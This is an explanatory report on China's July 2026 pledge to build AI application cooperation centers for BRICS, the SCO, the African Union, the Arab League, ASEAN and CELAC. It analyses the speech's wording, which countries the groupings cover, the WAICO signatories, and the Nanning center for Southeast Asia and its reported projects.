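# China's planned AI cooperation centers for six groupings of countries, announced by Xi Jinping in July 2026

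## What did Xi announce in Shanghai?

In a speech at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping promised that China would develop international AI application cooperation centers with six groupings of countries over five years. The centers are meant to help those countries use AI. The six groupings are BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), the African Union, the League of Arab States, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC). Xi made the promise in a single clause and named no sites, budgets or opening dates. China had already set up or begun building similar centers for three of the groupings.

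### The conference

WAIC is both a trade fair and a diplomatic meeting. In 2026 it ran from July 17 to 20, alongside a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Officials from 102 countries and international organizations attended, along with 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign guest speakers, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reported more than 400,000 visitors and intended purchases worth 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion). China Daily is a state newspaper, so these are the hosts' own figures, and the intended purchases may not become sales. Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026), written for the German broadcaster DW, reported that about 3,000 products were on display, including a smartphone that can operate apps by itself.

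Shanghai has hosted the conference every year since 2018, but Xi had never attended in person before 2026. Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Chinese leadership, gave the keynote in the two previous years, according to Lim and Lim (2026) in *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum*, a report for Singapore's Straits Times. Xi spoke for 20 minutes. Four guests also addressed the opening ceremony: President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand and United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres. All four endorsed Xi's proposals, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In China Daily's fuller report of their remarks, *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026), Tokayev and Anutin praise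 a different Chinese project, and none of the four mentions the centers.

That other project was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on July 16, the day before the speech, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity* makes clear that China is one of the 29, which several news reports obscured by writing that 29 countries had signed "with" China. Xi praised WAICO in one paragraph of the speech and promised the centers in the next, as something that China would do. He did not present them as a WAICO program, though readers can easily mistake them for one because the two announcements came a day apart.

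### The groupings and the idea of AI capacity

Four of the six groupings are regional organizations that China does not belong to. They are ASEAN in Southeast Asia, the League of Arab States, the African Union, and CELAC, which covers the Americas except the United States and Canada. China is a member of the other two. The SCO is a Eurasian political and security grouping founded 25 years before the speech (Yang, 2026, *SCO viewed as pillar for joint development*). BRICS is a grouping of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and it has since admitted others. China would therefore take part in the SCO and BRICS centers as a member of the grouping, and in the other four as an outside partner. Some countries belong to two or three of the groupings.

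Xi introduced the centers as a way to advance "global AI capacity building". AI capacity means the skilled people, computing power, data and institutions a country needs to use, adapt and maintain AI on its own. A health ministry that subscribes to a foreign chatbot has access to AI, but it lacks capacity until its own staff can adapt the system to local languages and records, run it on reliable computers, and repair it when it fails.

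Guests at the opening ceremony described the shortage similarly. Guterres warned that computing power, data and technical expertise remain concentrated in few hands and that developing countries receive very little AI investment. Tokayev said that no country should remain merely a consumer of AI and that every state should be able to develop its own digital infrastructure and institutions. Hun Manet asked for data infrastructure and for tools adapted to local needs. In *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* ("China has presented the world with a list of AI opportunities"), a commentary for the state-run China News Service, Wang (2026) cited the World Bank's finding that high-income countries account for 87% of AI models and 91% of venture capital funding, while low-income countries account for less than 0.1% of data center capacity.

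The word "application" in the centers' name suggests that they will help people use existing AI, for example in a port or a weather service, rather than supply computing power like a data center or look for new methods like a research laboratory. Ten months before the speech, China's economic planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), outlined what the center for Southeast Asia would do. The center would build AI infrastructure, offer open-source platforms (software that anyone may download and change) and train people, according to *China-ASEAN AI application center construction officially launched* (2025) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xi did not extend this description to the other five groupings. On the day of the speech, the NDRC and other departments also issued an action plan for international AI cooperation, whose eight areas include data, computing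 power, open source and applications, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### The sentence and its translations

Xi promised the centers near the end of the speech, after four general observations on how countries should govern AI. They are one of three commitments for "the next five years" in the official English version. The other two are to provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs and to enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese early-warning system for dangerous weather that uses AI.

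Xi gave numbers for two of the three undertakings but not for the centers, so there is no quantity to count them against. In an interview with Wu (2026) for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Danil Kerimi, vice-chair of an oversight committee at the World Intellectual Property Organization, called the 5,000 training places "a real number that will have to be met." Xinhua put the training places in the headline of its first short report, *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026), and did not mention the centers until the third paragraph.

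The foreign affairs office of Yunnan province published the Chinese and English texts of the speech side by side. In the English version of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), China is to "develop international AI application cooperation centers with" the six groupings. Where the English has "with", the Chinese has 面向 (*miànxiàng*), literally "facing toward", which is the ordinary way to name the audience or market that something is meant for. A closer translation would be "build international AI application cooperation centers for", or "oriented toward", ASEAN and the other groupings.

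The neighboring clause confirms this reading. It uses the same word, 面向, to introduce the 5,000 training places, and the official translators rendered it there as "provide developing countries with". The developing countries in that clause plainly receive the courses rather than help organize them. In the next clause, the translators rendered 面向 as "with" in the sense of "together with", which makes the groupings look like partners. The Foreign Ministry used the same English wording in its own summary of the speech, so this is how Beijing wants foreigners to understand the promise, and some of the centers may well work this way. Xi's Chinese sentence allows for joint centers but does not commit China to sharing ownership or control of them.

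Xi said that China would 建设 (*jiànshè*) the centers, a verb that can mean either constructing something new or building up something that already exists. The English translation, "develop", is similarly broad. Xi had used a more specific verb for WAICO a few paragraphs earlier, 成立 (*chénglì*), "to found", translated as "establishing". The looser verb hints that the centers may not be entirely new, but only weakly, because 建设 is also a stock word in Chinese official prose.

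Some reports from outside the Chinese government changed "develop" to "establish". The SCO's secretariat, one of the promised partners, reported on its website that China would "establish cooperation centers with partners from" the six groupings (*The World Artificial Intelligence Conference Opens in Shanghai*, 2026). This wording is also less specific about who the partners are, since "partners from" ASEAN could be a ministry, a university or a company in one member country, with no role for ASEAN as an organization. *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules*, published by IntelliNews, an outlet independent of the Chinese state, also describes a pledge "to establish" the centers, while Lim and Lim kept "develop" in the Straits Times.

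Many readers outside China will not have heard of the centers. The Associated Press (AP), whose reports newspapers and broadcasters around the world reprint, gave the number of training places and the number of countries for MAZU. But its report, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), said only that China "will expand AI cooperation" with the six groupings. An earlier version, ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026), has the same phrase. One apparent exception, Broadband Breakfast's *China's Xi Calls for More Global Efforts to Guide AI* (2026), ran the AP text beneath a line announcing "the establishment of AI cooperation centers". An editor there probably added the line, since the AP text below it doesn't mention centers and neither of the other two copies has it. Vaid's report for DW was vaguer still, mentioning plans to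 cooperate with several international bodies "to provide opportunities in the AI domain". The difference matters for judging whether China keeps its word, because almost any meeting or memorandum would count as expanded cooperation, while a promise to establish a center is kept only if the center exists.

### What Xi left open

Xi did not say how many centers there would be. Chinese nouns don't have to mark the plural, so his original sentence could refer to a single center serving all six groupings or to a dozen centers. The official English version says "centers", which rules out a single one. One for each grouping is the natural guess.

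**Sites.** Xi's sentence about the centers names no location, and its grammar doesn't imply one. He said the MAZU system would go into service in (在, *zài*) 30 countries, but he used no such word for the centers. The word 面向 ("oriented toward") doesn't imply a site abroad either. The center for Southeast Asia is in Nanning, a city in southern China, and Xinhua's *活力中国调研行丨走进中国—东盟国家人工智能应用合作中心* (2026), a photo report from a press visit in October, describes its work as 面向东盟, "oriented toward ASEAN". A center in a Chinese city would therefore satisfy the wording of Xi's promise.

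**Money and operators.** Xi did not say who would pay to build the centers, or who would cover salaries and computing once they opened. The only sum in his speech, one trillion yuan, is the size of China's own core AI industries. He also did not say who would run the centers. A Chinese ministry, a provincial government, a company or a joint board with the partner countries could do it, and the choice would decide whose priorities a center served. Wang's commentary, published the same evening, said the centers were meant for "cooperatively building" a whole shared ecosystem. That is the closest thing to a statement of purpose from the first day, but Wang gave no sites, sums or dates.

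It is unclear exactly when the five-year period ends. Counted from the speech, it ends in July 2031. But a few paragraphs earlier, Xi had used the same phrase, "the next five years", for China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which ends in 2030, and officials may work to that calendar. He also did not say whether the centers must be open by the end of the period or only under development, and he mentioned no intermediate steps.

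AI centers for three of the six groupings already existed or were under construction before Xi's speech. *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (China Daily, 2025) reported that the BRICS center already had a committee of companies attached to it in July 2025. Construction of the ASEAN center officially began that September. On June 2, 2026, six weeks before the speech, the SCO's secretary-general received the director of a China-SCO center for AI cooperation (SCO, 2026). Only the ASEAN center has Xi's phrase "application cooperation" in its name, so the other two might be what he had in mind or might be separate. If all three count, China could meet half of its promise by enlarging centers it had already started, but if none do, it would need to create a new one for each of these groupings.

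## Which countries do the six groupings cover?

The six groupings cover 120 countries besides China, with about five billion people, or roughly three-fifths of the world's population. Xi named the groupings but not the countries, and he did not say that every member would have a share in a center, so 120 is the most countries the centers could reach through these groupings. Nine of the 120 had no diplomatic relations with Beijing at the start of 2026, and two of the groupings have no secretariat that could sign an agreement.

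### Counting the members

The largest grouping is the African Union, which lists 55 members, including several, such as Mali and Niger, that it has suspended after coups. Suspended countries stay on the list, but their governments can't take part in the union's activities. CELAC has 33 members and the Arab League has 22. ASEAN lists eleven. Its newest member, Timor-Leste, joined on October 26, 2025, a month after construction of the center for Southeast Asia officially began. The SCO had ten full members at the time of the speech: Belarus, China, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

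The ten undisputed members of BRICS are Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Saudi Arabia may be the eleventh. BRICS leaders invited it in August 2023, and Brazil listed it as a member when it chaired the grouping in 2025, but the Saudi government has avoided confirming that it accepted. Its status doesn't affect the total number of countries covered by the six groupings, because Saudi Arabia is already counted as a member of the Arab League.

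The six lists have 142 entries, counting Saudi Arabia. Each row of the table adds one list, leaving out countries already in an earlier row.

| Grouping | Members | Already counted | New countries | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 55 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Arab League | 22 | 10 | 12 | 67 |
| ASEAN | 11 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| CELAC | 33 | 0 | 33 | 111 |
| SCO | 10 | 0 | 10 | 121 |
| BRICS | 11 | 11 | 0 | 121 |
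| Without China | | | −1 | 120 |

The ten countries in both the African Union and the Arab League are Algeria, Comoros, Djibouti, Egypt, Libya, Mauritania, Morocco, Somalia, Sudan and Tunisia. BRICS adds no countries, since each of its members also belongs to one of the other five groupings. For example, India, Russia and Iran are in the SCO, and Indonesia is in ASEAN. A BRICS center would give these countries a second route to Chinese help.

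Egypt is the only country that belongs to three of the groupings (the Arab League, the African Union and BRICS). If China builds one center for each grouping and opens it to all members, Egyptian officials could apply to three centers, while officials from Nigeria or Peru could apply to one.

Two of the 120, Palestine and the Sahrawi Republic, are not members of the United Nations. Palestine belongs to the Arab League, and China has recognized it since 1988. The Sahrawi Republic belongs to the African Union and claims Western Sahara, but Morocco controls most of the territory and China does not recognize the republic. The six groupings therefore include 118 of the 192 UN members other than China.

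### Who is left out, and who is included without being poor

The 74 UN members outside the six groupings are mostly rich countries in Europe, North America and the Pacific, but they also include some of the countries with the least AI capacity. The groupings leave out all twelve Pacific island states in the UN and six South Asian countries (Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka). Bangladesh, with about 175 million people, is the most populous developing country outside the groupings. Mongolia, Turkmenistan, Turkey, North Korea and the three countries of the South Caucasus are also outside them.

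Most of these gaps are more likely due to China choosing groupings it already works with than to a lack of diplomatic relations. Nine of the twelve Pacific states recognize Beijing, as do all the South Asian countries on the list except Bhutan, but neither region has a convenient grouping. The Pacific Islands Forum, the main regional body in the Pacific, includes Australia and New Zealand. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation has not held a summit since 2014 because of the conflict between India and Pakistan.

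China could include more of the countries left out without naming another grouping. Opening the SCO center to the organization's partner countries as well as its full members would add Afghanistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, the Maldives, Mongolia, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Turkey, but Bangladesh, Bhutan and the Pacific states would still not be covered. Including BRICS partners, such as Nigeria and Vietnam, would add no countries because all of them already belong to another of the six groupings. Separately from the centers, Xi promised the 5,000 training places to developing countries in general, including those outside the groupings.

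The groupings also include rich countries that have little need of aid. Singapore's income per person is among the highest in the world, and Qatar, Kuwait, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Brunei are also wealthy. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are spending heavily on data centers and training their own AI models. The World Bank classifies Russia, Chile, Uruguay and several Caribbean islands as high-income. India is much poorer per person but has one of the largest software industries in the world. A center for the whole Arab League would serve both Qatar and Yemen, and a course that suited engineers in Doha would be of little use to a ministry in Aden without reliable electricity. The richer members could help pay for a center or supply teachers if China wanted them to.

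### Members without relations with Beijing

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and has no diplomatic relations with countries that recognize the government in Taipei. At the start of 2026, eight members of the six groupings recognized it. Seven are in CELAC (Belize, Guatemala, Haiti, Paraguay, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines), and the eighth, Eswatini, is in the African Union. A ninth member, the Sahrawi Republic, also has no diplomatic relations with China, which does not recognize it for reasons unrelated to Taiwan.

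The list can change. Honduras switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 2023, and Nasry Asfura won its presidency in late 2025 after promising to switch back.

Membership in a grouping would entitle these countries to use its center, but Chinese practice might exclude them. China usually recruits foreign officials for its government training courses through its embassies, and it has no embassy in Paraguay or Eswatini. Their governments might also hesitate to send staff to an institution run from Beijing, because Taiwan gives them aid. For instance, Taiwan helped found a polytechnic university in Paraguay.

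China has treated countries that recognize Taiwan differently in Africa and in Latin America. Its main forum with Africa consists of China, the African Union's Commission and 53 countries, which are all the union's members except Eswatini and the Sahrawi Republic. China limited its offer of tariff-free trade to the same 53. Its forum with CELAC, however, formally includes all 33 CELAC members, including those that recognize Taiwan. If the new centers follow these precedents, Guatemala could at least attend meetings about a CELAC center, while Eswatini would probably have no part in an African one.

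The African Union might object to that. It has brought the Sahrawi Republic to its joint meetings with the European Union and Japan, neither of which recognizes the republic. China could avoid a dispute by making its agreement with one host country and then inviting participants one by one, but the center would then be for selected African countries rather than for the union.

### How the groupings compare with WAICO's signatories

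A country can be in one of the six groupings even if its government has never expressed interest in Chinese AI. Governments had to choose to sign the agreement founding WAICO, so the list of signatories better indicates which countries want to work with China on AI. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names only some of the 29 countries that signed on July 16. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a project through which European standards bodies follow Chinese policy, gives the full list. That list fits the regional breakdown in Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026), which counted ten African and twelve Asian signatories besides Russia.

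Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and the other six signed through their diplomats in China. The table sorts all 37 countries by grouping, so a country in two groupings appears twice.

| Grouping | Signed July 16 | Signed July 30–31 | Share of members | Most populous member that had not signed |
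|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo | 13 of 55 | Nigeria |
| Arab League | Algeria, Oman | Sudan | 3 of 22 | Egypt |
| ASEAN | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Vietnam | 7 of 11 | Philippines |
| CELAC | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 of 33 | Mexico |
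| SCO | Belarus, China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Iran | 9 of 10 | India |
| BRICS | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa | Iran | 7 of 11 | India |
| None of the six | Serbia | Georgia | | |

By the end of July, 34 of the 120 countries had signed. Support was strongest in the SCO, where every member except India signed, and weakest in the Arab League and CELAC. Of the 120, 12 have more than 100 million people. Six of these signed (Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and Vietnam) and six did not (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, India, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines). Thailand's prime minister praised WAICO at the opening ceremony in Shanghai, but his country had not signed. None of the eight countries that recognize Taipei signed, although SESEC says WAICO is open to any state.

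According to Xinhua, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on November 9 that WAICO had 38 founding members, one more than before, but he did not name the additional member. He also said that China had been the first to ratify the agreement.

SESEC cited a Chinese estimate that the 37 signatories account for nearly half of the world's population and territory. Their share of the population is closer to two-fifths, at about 3.4 billion people, 1.4 billion of them in China.

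Some of the countries that did not sign have closer ties to the United States. In June 2026 the United States signed a rival document, the AI Opportunity Statement, with 35 countries. Only Kazakhstan joined both, according to IntelliNews, which cited a Reuters source familiar with the Trump administration's position. A separate US-led initiative, begun in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips and AI, includes twelve of the countries that the centers might serve: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. Xi's promise does not require them to choose between China and the United States, and a government that declined to join WAICO might still send engineers to a training course. But not all 120 countries can be assumed to have accepted the offer.

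### What each grouping can do as a partner

The six groupings differ greatly in what they can sign, own and pay for. Four have a permanent secretariat and can make agreements in their own name, but CELAC and BRICS have neither a secretariat nor a founding treaty.

The African Union is the best equipped of the six groupings to be a partner. Its Commission, in Addis Ababa, signs agreements with outside governments, employs a large staff and has an office in China. The union also runs specialized institutions such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, and China built that agency's headquarters in Addis Ababa. An AI center could follow the same pattern, with China paying for the building and the union running the institution. Paying for salaries and maintenance would be harder, because the union already relies on outside donors for much of its program spending.

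The Arab League has a secretariat in Cairo and affiliated institutions, including a university for science, technology and maritime transport in Alexandria. It could sign an agreement and offer an institution to host a center. But it has little power to make its members carry out what they agree to, so a center would depend on governments willing to fund it.

ASEAN's charter, in force since December 2008, makes it a legal person that can sign agreements. But its secretariat in Jakarta has a modest role, which ASEAN describes as coordinating and helping the organization's other bodies make decisions. Members decide by consensus and contribute equally to the secretariat, so its budget can't exceed what the poorest member can afford. The governments themselves signed the memorandum that created the joint China-ASEAN center in Beijing, which was set up to promote trade, education and tourism.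 A jointly owned AI center might also need signatures from all eleven members and China. China needs no signatures from them to build a center on its own territory and invite Southeast Asians to use it.

The SCO's charter allows it to conclude treaties, own property and hold bank accounts. Its secretariat is in Beijing, which makes contact with Chinese ministries easy. But the SCO decides by consensus, so any member, including India, could block a center that needed its formal approval.

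BRICS works through a chair that passes to a different member each year. The chair can include a center in a summit declaration, but BRICS has no office to employ the center's staff or own its computers. One member has to set the center up under its own law, and the others can then endorse it or take part. The BRICS countries' development bank in Shanghai could lend money for such a project, but it is a separate institution with its own members, including Bangladesh, which is not in BRICS.

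CELAC also has a rotating presidency and no budget or development bank. It decides by consensus, and its members often disagree. Brazil, for example, withdrew from its activities in 2020 and came back in 2023 after a change of president. In practice, a center for CELAC would need a single host country, whose government would make an agreement with China. Unless the other 32 members secured a say in advance, they would depend on the terms those two governments negotiated.

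## Where is the center for Southeast Asia, and what does it do?

The center for Southeast Asia is in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, a region of southern China that borders Vietnam. It collects requests from ASEAN countries, looks for Chinese companies whose AI products could meet them, and gives those companies a place to exhibit and open offices. Guangxi proposed the center in March 2025, before Xi's speech, and journalists were touring the site by August of that year. It is the most developed of the centers that China might count toward Xi's promise. Nearly all the figures on its work come from Chinese state media, Guangxi officials or companies that exhibit there.

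### From a regional proposal to a national project

In March 2025, Guangxi's deputies to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, submitted a motion to set up a "China-ASEAN AI Innovation Cooperation Center" in their region, according to Global Times' *S.China's Guangxi proposes China-ASEAN AI innovation cooperation center* (2025). The deputies aimed to strengthen ties with ASEAN and grow Guangxi's economy, and they asked for more funds and incentives for the region's AI industry. Guangxi had recently set a target of more than 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in AI-related industrial output by 2027.

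Nanning officials announced the plan on March 18, according to China Daily's *Nanning to establish China-ASEAN AI center* (2025), and construction of an exhibition building started on April 3. China Daily's *Exhibition Center of China-ASEAN AI center starts construction* (2025) gave the building's size as about 19,000 square meters and listed a service hall, an AI exhibition hall, a "smart factory" and a training base for ASEAN. Guangxi had probably planned the project before its deputies proposed it, since construction started only about three weeks after the news of their motion.

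The center's opening date is harder to establish. VNA, Vietnam's state news agency, says the first phase began operating on June 30, 2025, over an area of 7.78 square kilometers, about 400 times the size of the exhibition building. The Guangxi government uses the same figure for a "core zone" in Nanning, according to China Daily's *China-ASEAN AI Center secures over 60 projects* (2025), so the figure must describe a whole district of the city. Journalists toured the center on August 27, according to *Nanning of S China's Guangxi cultivates AI industry oriented toward ASEAN* (2025) from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. But in early September builders were still working on the exhibition area and the incubation area for young companies.

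The "official launch of construction" on September 18, 2025, came more than five months after construction had started. It took place at a meeting of Chinese and ASEAN officials hosted by the NDRC and the Guangxi government. The ceremony's main effect was probably to turn a regional project into a national one. The center was renamed at about the same time, and the NDRC, rather than city officials, described what it would do.

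Since then the center has mostly received visitors and signed agreements. To Lam, Vietnam's president and Communist Party leader, toured it on April 17, 2026. Chinese journalists who visited that October found glasses that translate Vietnamese into Chinese, a machine for diagnosis in traditional Chinese medicine, and robots that sold coffee and played Chinese chess. On December 7, 2026, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported that Nanning had yet to bring parts of the project into use, including a research base for companies and a secure zone for sharing data (*广西南宁：加速打造面向东盟的人工智能高地*, "Nanning, Guangxi: speeding up the building of an AI hub oriented toward ASEAN").

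### One center with several names

The center was originally called the China-ASEAN AI *Innovation* Cooperation Center. Its formal name has been the China-ASEAN Countries AI *Application* Cooperation Center since September 2025. Xinhua's *In pics* (2026) uses the new name, but Science and Technology Daily was still using the old one in December 2026.

Both names refer to the same place. The Chinese press uses one nickname for both, 南A中心 (*Nán A zhōngxīn*), from the first syllable of Nanning and the letter A. Because *nan* also means "south", some English reports call it the "South A Center".

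Translators have added to the confusion. The Chinese word 国家 (*guójiā*) in the formal name means "countries" here, but it can also mean "national", so *Guangxi builds a core hub for China-ASEAN smart city cooperation*, an article on a Malaysian website, calls the center the "China-ASEAN National AI Application Cooperation Center". CCPIT called it a "Collaborative Innovation Center". There is only one center in Nanning, but a reader going by the names could easily count four or five.

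In July 2026, Xi promised centers for "application cooperation". The names of the BRICS and SCO centers lack that phrase, but so did the Nanning center's name until ten months before the speech, and China could rename the other two just as easily.

### How the center is supposed to work

Guangxi has few leading AI companies of its own, so its officials describe a three-step process in almost every announcement: companies in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou develop products, partners in Guangxi adapt them for Southeast Asia, and customers in ASEAN countries use them. Hu Yu, the center's full-time deputy director, compared Nanning to a sluice gate between Chinese technology upstream and the varied needs of ASEAN countries downstream, according to China News Service.

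Xinhua says the center is meant to be a public service desk, a showroom, an operations office and a place where projects can find capital. Its most concrete task is matching supply with demand. By December 2025 it had published 54 opportunities for using AI and 84 needs from ASEAN countries.

"Integration" can mean several things, most obviously language, since a product trained on Chinese may be useless to a farmer who speaks Khmer or Lao. Guangxi has promoted two standards for collections of text and speech in ASEAN languages, one on how to build them and one on how to judge their quality. Both are "group standards", which in China come from industry associations and are usually voluntary. The region has also offered research money through its 2026 science program. The program's guide for applicants, *2026年广西科技计划项目申报指南（第二版）* (issued in December 2025), includes one line of projects on speech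 data in ASEAN languages and another on supporting new AI ventures oriented toward ASEAN.

A product may also need other equipment. Jiejiarun, an agricultural technology company that exhibits at the center, has a model that assesses whether land suits blueberries or bananas. On farms, the company connects its software to weather stations, insect monitors and soil sensors. Its managers told Xinhua in October 2026 that their systems control irrigation in vegetable greenhouses in Kampong Chhnang, Cambodia, and help manage a banana plantation of more than 4,000 *mu* (about 270 hectares) near Pakse, Laos. They told China News Service that the company had 30 agricultural projects in Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia and other countries. These claims come from the company, and the reports quote no Cambodian or Lao farmers.

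Guangxi also wants to sell computing. Nanning's largest cluster of AI computers is in an industrial park called Wuxiang Cloud Valley, where the company Runjian runs what it calls a "token factory". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Runjian says its servers can process up to 200 billion tokens an hour, and it bills customers for what they use. Science and Technology Daily reported in December that Nanning companies had signed overseas orders for tokens. The city is also building an international communications gateway, which should cut the delay on the line to Hanoi to 18 milliseconds.

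A company in Hanoi could then run its software on computers in Nanning with little delay. That may be cheap and convenient, but the machines and the people who maintain them stay in China, so Vietnam gets access to AI without gaining its own AI capacity. Some of Guangxi's other projects leave more in the countries they serve. Runjian says it has taken on more than 500 projects in ASEAN countries, and it also builds data centers.

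The plan included training from the beginning, and the exhibition building was to house a training base. A 2026 example is the work of the dental hospital of Guangxi Medical University, where staff have developed an interpreting system for more than ten Southeast Asian languages and a virtual-reality simulator on which dentists in ASEAN countries can practice without traveling to China. VNA's *China–ASEAN AI cooperation centre drives regional tech cooperation* mentions courses for engineers and data specialists and "open-source AI alliances", but doesn't name the alliances' members. Guangxi publishes totals for the center's projects and companies, but not for the people it has trained.

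Products can in principle move in the other direction too. Thawatchai Boonlert, a professor at Mahasarakham University in Thailand, said in March 2026 that his team planned to enter the center with software that detects changes in urban land use, and hoped to reach customers across ASEAN that way. Southeast Asian products like this are rare in the scheme, in which the region is otherwise mainly a market.

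### A request from Laos

In March 2026 Guangxi began a cross-border version of 揭榜挂帅 (*jiēbǎng guàshuài*, roughly "take down the notice and take command"), a method Chinese governments have used at home for several years. An agency publicly posts a technical problem, and any qualified team may offer to solve it. In Guangxi's version, ASEAN sets the question, Guangxi posts it, and teams work together on the answer, according to a technical official at the Lao civil aviation authority quoted in Science and Technology Daily's *开创“高精度、强赋能”的AI合作新范式* (September 2026), an article on AI cooperation with ASEAN.

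Guangxi published the first 14 cross-border calls on September 16, 2026, at a technology conference in Nanning. They came from seven ASEAN countries, including Brunei, Indonesia and Laos. One Indonesian call is for a system to inspect highways from the air and the ground. Another is for machines to help collect oil palm fruit. Sun Ruijun, who heads Guangxi's science and technology department, told Xinhua that Guangxi would carry out more than 100 projects for ASEAN over the next three years.

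The call from Laos concerns airports. Ground crews have to check runways and taxiways for cracks and loose objects, which can damage an aircraft, and the Lao civil aviation authority wants drones and AI to do part of this work. Under the scheme, the request should pass through five steps:

1. The Lao authority describes what it needs.
2. Guangxi sorts the requests from different countries and publishes the call.
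3. Chinese teams bid for the work.
4. The chosen team adapts its technology in Guangxi, together with researchers from ASEAN.
5. The team delivers the system to Laos.

By mid-September the request had completed the second step. The Lao official welcomed the change, saying that the authority used to listen passively to sales presentations but could now put forward the real problems of Lao airports and attract the most suitable Chinese team. The reports from that week name no bidder, budget, deadline or airport. They also do not say who would pay for the system, who would repair it or who would keep the images. Science and Technology Daily's December report on Nanning's progress in AI does not mention the calls.

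The September reports also do not name the Nanning center as the organizer. The regional science department ran the calls, and the center publishes its own lists of needs. Both efforts follow the same three-link chain and may well share staff or contacts, but a successful airport system would not necessarily be the center's achievement.

Another Lao project is much further along. China Southern Power Grid, a state-owned electricity company, developed a model that looks for faults in drone photographs of power lines. Xinhua reported on September 20, 2026, that the model had processed 26,000 images of four transmission lines in Laos and found about 3,600 defects. An inspector at the Lao state transmission company said that staff used to check the photographs one by one, while the model processes more than a thousand in a few minutes.

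This is good evidence that the system has been put to work in Laos, though the inspector was speaking to a Chinese state news agency. The numbers don't show how well the system worked, because Xinhua doesn't report how many of the 3,600 defects were false alarms or how many faults the model missed. A utility would want to know both before it stopped checking by hand. Xinhua also doesn't say what part, if any, the Nanning center played.

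### What the project figures count

Guangxi reports the center's progress mainly as a number of signed projects. Four sets of figures have appeared since it opened.

| Date of the figures | Chinese side | Foreign side | Covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 51 domestic projects | 16 projects based in ASEAN countries | The center | China Daily, from the Guangxi government |
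| December 2025 | 61 domestic projects | 14 ASEAN companies | The center | Xinhua |
| August 2026 | 102 domestic projects | 19 foreign-funded AI companies | The center and its attached business park | Xinhua |
| Published December 7, 2026 | 134 domestic projects | 20 foreign-funded AI companies | The center (park not mentioned) | Science and Technology Daily |

The foreign column doesn't show whether foreign interest dipped and then recovered, because its unit changes twice. The first figure counts projects, and one company can have several. The second counts companies from ASEAN countries that had signed something. The third and fourth count foreign-funded companies that had set up in Nanning, wherever their money came from. Chinese investment statistics usually treat money from Hong Kong as foreign, so some of the 19 companies may have no connection with Southeast Asia.

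The domestic column uses the same unit throughout, but the August 2026 figure includes the business park and the two earlier ones apparently do not. Some of the increase from 61 to 102 may therefore come from companies that signed with the park. There was probably some other growth, since the total rose again by December, but its size is uncertain. All the totals are cumulative, so they could still include projects that failed after signing.

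VNA wrongly dated the figures of 51 and 16 to the end of 2025. Guangxi had already published them on September 5 of that year.

None of these reports lists the projects or gives their value. When a Chinese local government announces "signed projects", it usually means that companies have agreed to invest or open an office in its area. So a domestic project in Nanning may be a Beijing robot maker's promise to rent space there, with no customer yet in any ASEAN country. Even after a signed sale, the supplier has to obtain local data, adapt the language, satisfy the country's regulators and train the people who will use the product, and someone has to pay for repairs after the first year.

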